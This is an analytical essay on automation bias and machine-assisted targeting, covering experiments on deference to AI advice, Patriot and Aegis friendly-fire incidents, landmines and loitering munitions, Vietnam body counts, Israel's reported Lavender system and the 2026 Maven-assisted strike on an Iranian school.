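Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to such advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. A "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer that was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their first answer. Each participant played five practice rounds and then ten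 more, and some rounds offered no advice, as a control.

They changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. If the advice was right half the time, it would have contradicted their answers in about half of those rounds, so they probably changed their answers in nearly half of the cases where it did.

Reliance on the machine first rose with expertise and then fell. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single index. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. A short course on AI could therefore make an approver more trusting than no course at all, although the survey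 compared different people and didn't follow anyone through training.

Other influences were smaller. Telling participants that the algorithm had been tested extensively raised switching by less than two percentage points, and a harder picture raised it by 3.5 points.

But switching isn't the same as automation bias, because it includes following good advice. Participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, hardly better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to listen to anyone who claimed to know more. The survey is useful for comparing groups, but we can't use it to estimate how often a trained officer would approve a bad target.

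### The West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the results of giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. It compares the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

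Those percentages are low partly because the advice was right in many of the trials. The more useful figure for an approver is the chance of following the advice when it is wrong, which the researchers' statistical model estimates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

This is encouraging for armed forces, and it is better evidence about them than a survey of civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, but they admit they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right against 52%. The gap remains after the model adjusts for that, but the model can't adjust for the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became familiar to almost everyone. The cadets' figure is also based on only 20 mistakes, and cadets are not yet experienced officers.

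Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That would be a serious problem, but the figure is probably misleading. They say they looked for cases where the advice contradicted a participant's first answer. However, their comparison has 516 trials, which is close to the expected total number of easy trials with AI advice (236 cadets with five easy rounds each, 44% of them with advice, gives about 519). The comparison therefore seems to include trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept his answer after the AI agreed would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

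Cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told it was extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, and in real life it usually would be. In the experiment, though, whether the advice was right was random under both descriptions. An army that certifies its targeting software as well tested may make its officers more likely to accept the software's mistakes, which is a particular concern if the tests took place somewhere with many more fighters.

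### Judging people instead of aircraft

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested a decision closer to the one an approver of human targets would face. In two experiments, participants tried to tell enemy combatants from civilians in uncertain images, with a robot advising them. The robot sometimes disagreed at random, and participants reversed their identifications in response. They trusted a physically present robot no more than one on a screen, and the most humanlike virtual robot only modestly more than the least humanlike.

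Random disagreement is a good way to measure deference, because the robot's objection contains no information about the image. It is less useful for predicting errors in the field, both because the participants knew that nobody would die and because real software is usually better than random, so deferring to it will sometimes correct a human mistake.

All of these experiments ask people to judge first and then hear the advice. An officer reviewing a target list sees the software's proposal first and may never form a view of his own. That could well make him more deferential than the participants were, so the experiments may underestimate the problem. Kahn and colleagues also point out that their design can't detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, an approver might not look for a family in a building because the software hadn't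 flagged one.

Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures tell staff to trust the software more than its accuracy justifies, the results can be bad even when no individual is biased. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Patriot air-defence system, where a practice of defaulting to automated settings contributed to fatal accidents in 2003. The time spent on review also matters. Press reports said that Israeli officers spent only seconds reviewing names from a system called Lavender, but those reports remain disputed.

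### Approval further down the list

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Precision is lower further down a ranked list, so an approver who starts at the top will have learned to trust the software by the time it becomes unreliable.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of 50 fighters among 1,000 people, an approver accepts every fighter and mistakenly accepts one civilian in ten. That probably overstates the approver's accuracy, since the cadets got 23% of their practice answers wrong with no time limit and nobody misleading them.

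With a cutoff of 2, the software selects 25 fighters and 22 civilians. The human approver then rejects all but about two of the civilians, which raises precision from 54% to about 92%. On these numbers, human approval is very valuable.

If the commander later lowers the cutoff from 1 to 0, the software adds seven fighters and 324 civilians. If the same approver is as careful as before, he accepts all seven fighters and about 32 of the civilians, so more than four in five of the people he approves are civilians. If the early successes have made him less careful and he now accepts one civilian in four, he approves 81 civilians.

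## The record of weapons that select and engage on their own

For more than forty years, armed forces have used weapons that rank and engage targets by themselves. In the best-known accidents, a weapon or its crew misidentified one or two aircraft as attackers and fired at them. The weapon did not go on to engage everyone present, and if every such weapon did that, the results would be hard to hide.

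### Missiles, empty sea and a watching crew

Most experience with weapons that select and engage targets on their own comes from air defence. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists the automated features of 28 air defence systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that the Phalanx, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis system have for decades been able to engage targets without a person firing each shot.

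Much of the good record comes from militaries using these weapons mostly against missiles and warships and away from civilians. Some militaries put up barriers to keep civilians out, according to the ICRC. Many of the weapons are also fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who can cancel an attack.

Some weapons can operate without one of these limits because another is very tight. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The drone isn't fixed in place, but its target profile is a radar signal, which a person on foot can't produce.

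The record therefore counts against the simple claim, but forty years of use is weaker evidence about the risk to people than it might seem, because few of these weapons have had many bystanders within reach. If a gun is surrounded by empty sea, a very bad definition of a threat can go unnoticed. Iraq in 2003 was a harder test for the Patriot, which had to distinguish a few enemy missiles from many friendly aircraft.

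### How the Patriot came to run on automatic

The Patriot fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system as an engineering psychologist. He explains that in semi-automatic mode the Patriot can't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, and only this mode makes it an autonomous weapon system.

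The logic of the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States built in the 1970s to defend against the opening salvo of a nuclear war. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space, whereas the Patriot operates in much busier airspace. Hawley calls the Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

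That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through every step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and the Army came out of the war "very full of itself", as Hawley puts it. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but it had little effect.

In 2003 Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense. The board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

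### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

As the Tornado began its descent at about 18,000 feet, its path matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar signals and so would have been aimed at the battery. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent a friend-or-foe challenge and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

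The symbol was wrong, but the software had applied its rules correctly. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The board also believed that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms.

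The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit didn't display. A second, simpler friend-or-foe signal might still have identified the aircraft, but the missile battery hadn't loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air.

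*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributing factors, which seems the better account. With thousands of aircraft in the air, some transponders are bound to fail, and a safe system has to be designed for that. A person approved this engagement but had little information besides the symbol.

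### The F/A-18

Commanders responded by having batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when Patriot missiles shot him down. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also identified the jet as a missile. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

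Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference created a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found White's jet instead.

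These accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. In Central Command's account, several people shared a mistake and acted on it. In Hawley's, the machine took the last step, firing, without anyone intending it to, which is much closer to what people fear from autonomous weapons. Hawley assessed the accidents for the Army, but his paper is a mostly personal account. The Defense Science Board also warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either version.

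The second look failed in both. In Central Command's version, it failed because the stations' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. If three stations each misread one friendly jet in 100, all three would misread the same jet one time in a million if their errors were independent, but they could do so as often as one time in 100 if the same thing fooled all of them.

After White's death, the Air Force imposed a much blunter rule that barred the Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This stopped them from firing for the rest of the campaign. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to get such permission, so the rule in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

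### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the thirty days of the campaign. Patriots shot down two of these aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. This is the best evidence in the record that an automated weapon doesn't engage everything it can detect, because the Patriots could detect a great many aircraft they were supposed to leave alone.

But Hawley counts only 11 engagements, so nearly one in five hit a friendly aircraft, and precision was about 82%. This is compatible with the earlier figure because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The same effect made a fairly good scorer so dangerous among 950 civilians. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and the Patriots had hit them all and made the same two mistakes, precision would have been 99.8%.

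The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for the 2003 Iraq war. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also found that the friend-or-foe system had performed badly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

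Training made matters worse. For 12 years, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had atrophied, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army later changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003. Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews still made similar mistakes in tests of new software, particularly when the tests departed from the script.

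### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. All 290 people aboard died, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The captain, William Rogers, gave the order, so the engagement was not autonomous. But the crew misread the ship's Aegis system, then the most sophisticated air-defence system in the world.

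*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), written by the director of the Navy's history office, gives a step-by-step account. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off 27 minutes late from an airport that the Iranian military also used. An operator picked up a military friend-or-foe signal, most likely from an F-14 fighter on the ground, and wrongly attached it to the airliner. Another sailor checked the flight schedule but overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones, and the plane was late.

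Aegis labels each aircraft it follows with a track number. The airliner was number 4474 until the computer matched it with a track from another American ship and adopted that ship's number, 4131. The computer then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet. The airliner was climbing and flying more slowly than that.

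Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the altitude mistake the most puzzling of all. In his review, part of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), he said that the Aegis sensor data was accurate and that the system was never meant to identify types of aircraft. But he suggested that its large screen might show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

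Before anyone called the airliner an F-14, its label was "unidentified assumed hostile". In defending the captain, Crowe said he thought the crew would probably have done the same thing under that label. He argued that a correct reading of the friend-or-foe signal would have proved little, because an attacker might send a civilian signal or none, and that the airliner's position in a civilian air corridor also proved little, because an attacker might hide in one.

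Each of these points is reasonable by itself, but together they left the airliner with almost no way to look innocent except by answering the radio. The Vincennes sent ten warnings on distress frequencies and none on the air traffic control frequencies, where the pilot was talking to controllers for much of the flight. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft until somebody proved otherwise, and "the proof never came".

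In fairness to Rogers, he had less than five minutes to decide after first hearing of the aircraft, during a gun battle, and Iran had been flying F-14s from the same airport that week. Crowe put the main blame on Iran. Cox is less forgiving, noting that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters against standing orders and that Crowe later admitted he had been wrong to say otherwise.

Commander David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, even though his ship had a less capable radar. He had heard that it was an F-14, but he saw it climbing steadily and detected none of an F-14's emissions. He pointed his missile radar at it, which would probably have made a fighter react, and it didn't react. Carlson didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed that a ship with Aegis had better information than he did.

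### Two jets in a minute

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, was defending an American carrier group in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* describes the Navy's investigation of what followed.

The Gettysburg's data link and friend-or-foe system had been failing for weeks, and its crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s returning to the carrier were labeled "unknown". Within about a minute, the ship fired a missile at each of them. The first missile hit its jet just after both crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire.

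Someone then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Almost five minutes passed before the officer in charge of the watch ordered a cease-fire.

People made these decisions, and the U.S. Navy, in its summary, blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. But of all these accidents, this one most resembles a weapon working its way down a list. It also shows why misidentification may not be limited to one target. A broken data link can make every friendly aircraft in the sky appear unknown, and a crew or machine that engages unknowns in order would then have a list of friendly aircraft to engage.

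### What would have saved each aircraft

An aircraft can be shot down because someone misclassifies it, because the target category is too broad, or because a person who could have stopped the attack doesn't. All three failures have occurred, and no single remedy would have worked in every case.

A working transponder would have saved the Tornado. Even without one, a narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile would have saved it, and a more patient crew probably would have too. If Crowe was right about Flight 655, correcting the F-14 label would not have prevented the shootdown, because the crew would still have assumed that an unidentified aircraft was hostile. They needed a different definition, or a captain willing to doubt the one he had. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, no definition of a missile would have helped, because the radar showed a missile that didn't exist. Someone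 needed to check whether any other evidence supported the radar reading.

Buying better identification equipment is a natural response to accidents like these and would clearly help, but it does much less to address a rule that treats anything unidentified as hostile.

Investigators could work most of this out because the older systems follow fixed rules. The British board, for example, could identify the exact criteria the Tornado had met. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that weapons based on machine learning will be harder to examine, since nobody writes their rules down and their errors in unfamiliar conditions are hard to predict. For example, it says a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would do badly in Germany or Russia. This seems right, although human errors can be hard to explain too. The 1988 investigation never satisfactorily explained why a sailor reported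 that an airliner was descending when it was climbing.

### Landmines

An anti-personnel mine engages the first person who matches its target profile, without ranking targets. Nearly everyone is heavy enough to match it.

A single mine stops after one explosion, but a minefield keeps engaging people until it runs out of mines, people stop walking there, or somebody clears it. It therefore comes closer than any air-defence system to engaging everyone present, and it needs only a wide target profile and a long time to do so, without software, a threat value or an objective.

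Suppose that 20 soldiers and five civilians use a path each day during a war. If each of them is equally likely to step on a mine, there is an 80% chance that the next victim will be a soldier. When the war ends, the soldiers go home and 25 civilians use the path. The chance that the next victim will be a soldier falls to zero, though the mine has not changed. A sensor that could distinguish soldiers from civilians would solve this problem, but it could not detect whether a soldier on the path was still at war.

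This is why the duration of an engagement matters as much as the profile. A Phalanx crew can switch the gun off when the danger passes. Whoever laid a minefield may have died or lost the map. (Many states eventually banned anti-personnel mines altogether.)

### Kargu-2, V2U and the drones over Ukraine

The newest weapons that may count as autonomous are loitering munitions, drones that fly around looking for a target and destroy themselves by hitting it. The evidence about them is much weaker than the evidence about the Patriot because it comes mostly from manufacturers and armies at war.

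The best-known claim concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, in Libya's civil war. As Just Security recounts, a 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council described Libyan government forces using the drone against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to the operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

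A drone that attacks without a data connection isn't necessarily an autonomous weapon system. If an operator chooses a truck on a screen, loses the signal and lets the drone finish the attack, a person selected the target. If the operator instead sends the drone to an area and lets it find a truck for itself, it is an autonomous weapon system. The Kargu-2 may have been the first such drone to hunt people, but the public dispute doesn't establish that it was.

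Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U as an autonomous loitering munition deployed in February 2025. Its sensors and software let it operate where jamming blocks radio control, and it can reportedly find, select and engage targets without an operator. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming, but it is also well placed to examine the ones that crash. Even if the account is accurate, it covers only what the drone can do, not how often Russia lets it choose targets or what its target profile contains.

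Ukraine's own drones also perform some flight and targeting tasks themselves. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, small quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia. Operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then correct their course after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard cameras, and detonate on impact. Software apparently did some ranking within a group of targets that people had chosen on an airfield, much like the older practice the ICRC describes. A 2026 Just Security article gives no example of a Ukrainian weapon that chose its targets without an operator, so it is unclear how far Ukraine has gone since Spiderweb.

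A loitering munition can engage only once, but an army can launch hundreds of them. If each one independently attacks the best match it can find, the last to arrive will select from whatever the others have left, and the limit of one target per drone does not restrain the group. In that respect, they are like a minefield that can move in search of people. The ICRC warns that militaries are already loosening the limits on where they use autonomous weapons and against what.

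Some of the remaining limits are only choices about how to use the equipment. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that the operator still made the final decision to engage. If both statements are accurate, the Altius requires a person's approval largely because its makers and users have chosen to require it. An army that keeps losing its radio links would have a strong reason to drop that requirement.

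## The record of target lists, thresholds and kill counts

Armed forces have also worked through long target lists with people approving the strikes. A person who approves whatever comes next on a list can get as far down it as a machine can. None of these cases involved an autonomous weapon system. The software was for decision support, and one army, which measured progress by counting the dead, used hardly any software.

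More people can become targets when the target list grows, the engagement threshold falls, or the definition of a target widens. Software can lengthen a list by itself, but a person usually has to decide to lower a threshold or widen a definition. It therefore helps to ask in each case which of these happened and who was responsible.

### Counting trucks in Laos

In late 1967 the US Air Force began dropping microphones and vibration sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. The programme, Igloo White, cost roughly a billion dollars a year. Aircraft relayed the sensors' signals to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where analysts used IBM computers to estimate where a convoy was and where it would be next. The centre then passed coordinates to strike aircraft, whose crews often never saw the trucks.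 Things other than trucks also produced the noise and vibration that the sensors detected, and the North Vietnamese reportedly played recordings of engines to fool them.

The Air Force judged the campaign largely by the number of trucks it destroyed, and few people believed its figures. A 1971 Senate staff report noted that the previous year's claims greatly exceeded the number of trucks that the American embassy in Laos thought existed in all of North Vietnam. Reconnaissance aircraft found so few wrecks in daylight that airmen joked about a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" that devoured them at night. Officials commonly discounted the claims by about 30%.

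Crews could have claimed more trucks than the enemy's whole stock without making up kills, because North Vietnam imported replacements from the Soviet Union and China, its repair crews towed wrecks away, and a truck hit twice could be counted twice. That also made the count a poor measure of the Air Force's goal of reducing the supplies that reached the South. Despite the claimed kills, North Vietnam invaded with tanks and heavy artillery in the spring of 1972.

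Igloo White probably added many targets to the list, since most of these convoys moved at night and under trees. There is less evidence that it widened the definition of a target, which remained a truck on a military road. The definition of "destroyed" did become looser, mostly because of people who needed good numbers.

### 10,889 dead and 748 weapons

The same incentive did far more harm when it applied to counting people. The war in South Vietnam had no front line whose movement could show who was winning, so the US Army relied heavily on the body count, the number of enemy soldiers it reported killed. Officers knew that a high count helped their careers.

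Operation Speedy Express ran from December 1968 to May 1969 in the Mekong Delta, one of the most densely populated parts of the country. Major General Julian Ewell, who commanded the 9th Infantry Division, pressed his units hard for kills. The division reported 10,889 enemy dead and captured 748 weapons, or about one for every fifteen dead. In 1972, Kevin Buckley argued in a *Newsweek* investigation that thousands of the dead were civilians.

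The division explained the gap by saying that it had killed many people at night or from helicopters, so nobody had collected their weapons, and that many guerrillas in the delta didn't carry one. Both explanations are plausible, but they are also reasons to doubt the count, because a helicopter crew firing at unarmed figures in the dark is badly placed to tell guerrillas from farmers.

An internal Army inquiry later estimated that the operation had killed between 5,000 and 7,000 civilians. If the division counted all of them as enemy dead, between 36% and 54% of the people in its count were actually enemy. The share may have been higher, because the count may have left out some of the civilians.

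The definition of the enemy could widen without an order. Suppose two companies each kill ten people, four of them certainly fighters and six of unknown status. A strict captain reports four enemy dead, and a lax one reports ten. The general then asks the strict captain why he is doing so badly. After a few months, the strict captain has either changed his standard or lost his command, and the whole division counts unknown people as enemies. Units that count the dead this way also have less reason to be careful about whom they shoot.

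In a survey of generals who had served in Vietnam, published in 1977 by the retired general Douglas Kinnard, 61% said that the body count was often inflated. Captured weapons were a useful check on the count, because a unit that reported a dead civilian as an enemy fighter would not have a captured rifle to match. A target list needs a similar check, based on a measure that doesn't improve just because the list gets longer.

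### Lavender's movable threshold

In April 2024, six months into the war in Gaza, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* described a system that gave Israeli officers a target list. Its sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the army trained the software on data about known militants and had it look for similar features in the rest of the population, such as being in a chat group with a militant or changing phones often. As Fortune (2024) also recounts, each person received a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 Palestinians, under 2% of Gaza's population, as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

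That number depended on where the army set the threshold. One officer told the magazine that the threshold changed all the time, and that when the army defined a Hamas operative broadly, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Another said that they were under constant pressure to find more targets, and that on days without enough of them they attacked at a lower threshold. If that is accurate, the threshold could not limit the number of targets, because the army lowered it whenever it wanted more.

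The army widened its definition of a target before the threshold changed. The officers said that it had previously reserved this kind of strike, on a named person at home, for senior commanders. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, it extended the practice to every member of the armed wings. Analysts could investigate a few dozen commanders by hand but not tens of thousands of ordinary members, which is why the software was so useful. Lavender therefore does not seem to have caused the policy, but the policy would have been much harder to carry out without it.

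The reported error rate was about 10%, based on a staff check of a random sample of several hundred names. After that check, the army gave officers sweeping approval to use the system's lists. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would be wrongly marked. The true figure could easily be higher. Names further down the list are less likely to be correct, so a sample taken at one threshold overstates precision at a lower one. One source said the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people checking the sample used the same broad definition, they would have recorded some civilians as correctly marked.

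### Twenty seconds

The officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check would catch a case in which a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but not one in which the software had wrongly identified a man as a militant.

Even with 37,000 names on the list, the army could have spent much longer than 20 seconds on each. At that pace, one officer could review the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days. Thirty officers could have spent ten minutes on each name in the same time. Ten minutes may still be too little to decide whether somebody should die, but the choice of 20 seconds reflects how much the army valued the review.

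Even a perfect review would have protected only the people wrongly named, who were probably a minority of the civilians at risk. The sources said that the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant early in the war, and far more for a senior commander. The reporter Yuval Abraham told Democracy Now! that a second system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a man on the list had gone home, where he was likely to be with his family. For junior targets, the sources said, the army preferred unguided bombs because it didn't want to waste expensive ones. The price of ammunition therefore failed to restrain the strikes, much as the assignment formula would suggest, because the army used cheaper and less accurate weapons on low-value targets.

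The error rate matters little in such a policy. If 100 strikes on family homes each killed the man on the list and five other people, all civilians, the reported 10% error rate would mean that 90 of the 600 dead were militants, or 15%. Software that never made a mistake would raise that number only to 100, or 17%.

### What Israel denied

The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, The Washington Times (2024) reported the same day. In its fuller statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said the database was not a list of people whom forces could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. A few days later, a spokesman, Nadav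 Shoshani, defended Lavender as a tool for collecting and analysing information before operations (UPI, 2024).

The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that the system exists. A database that cross-references intelligence can also produce a score, and an army can require independent checks that its officers skip under pressure. The accounts mainly disagree about how officers used the output in the autumn of 2023, which the written rules can't settle.

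Later reporting supports parts of the original story. A *Washington Post* investigation, carried by the NZ Herald, drew on documents and more than a dozen people familiar with the military's systems. Steven Feldstein, who studies military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, noted in it that the military appeared to have loosened its limit on civilian casualties during the war. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, and that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the military gives access to its systems. The existence of the software and its use in intelligence work therefore seem well established. The claims about the 20 seconds, the 10% and the falling threshold still rest mostly on anonymous sources. There is some reason to believe these sources,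 because they had direct experience and were admitting to things that reflect badly on themselves.

### A thousand targets in a day

The American counterpart began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to have computers pick out objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The system combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff plan strikes. The United States used the system when it attacked Iran alongside Israel on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

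Reports differ on how much of this the software did. According to Military Times, Maven used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that Claude had a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents, while Maven itself could suggest targets and help to rank them. He also reports that most fixed targets would have come from lists the military had built up over decades. These accounts are compatible if the software mostly sorted and packaged targets that people had already recorded, but the Pentagon hasn't publicly explained what the software did.

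A ranking by strategic importance, unlike one by threat value, puts first whatever it would hurt the enemy most to lose, so a headquarters may rank above a missile battery that is about to fire. Neither ranking shows that an entry is an eligible target.

### How a school stayed on the list

One of the targets in those first hours was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The fullest account of how this happened, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

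The building stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by about 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder adds that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated that database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry.

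In February 2026 staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, entered the site into Maven under its old label as a Guard facility. Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and Maven did in minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken hours. Some of the staff expected the software to flag out-of-date intelligence, though the officials couldn't say why. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

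Lawyers, imagery specialists and commanders normally review a target after that. The New Indian Express, summarising the same officials' accounts, reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Each reviewer seems to have started from the same wrong record, so their agreement was weak evidence that the label was correct, as it was with the Patriot stations that misread Lieutenant White's jet.

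Nobody from the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm reviewed the school. The Pentagon had built up these units after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut them by about 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site, according to the Los Angeles Times.

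### Old data or too little time?

Former officials who spoke to Albergotti in March blamed people, because analysts had missed the changes or failed to record them where they mattered. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge of the strike, likewise told Military Times that the missiles had almost certainly hit the coordinates they were given.

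The dates support this reading, since the record was wrong for about nine years and for most of that time nobody was in a hurry. Planners might well have hit the school even if they had spent six months on the assault, had they used the same database and old pictures.

But the officials who described the inquiry in September put much of the blame on the pace, together with staff cuts and too much reliance on Maven. The last check before a strike exists partly to catch old database errors before anyone acts on them. The check needed here was quick. Ten minutes of searching for each of 1,000 targets comes to about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 analysts. Military planners also had an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it, and that one former official considered it unthinkable to skip it on the first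 day of a campaign.

The old data explains why the school was on the list, but the people who approved the list also bear responsibility. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Speed made the failure more likely, but commanders could have avoided it by assigning more people to check targets or by hitting fewer targets on the first day.

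Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind each target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature has already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it also suggests that the list had other bad entries besides the school.

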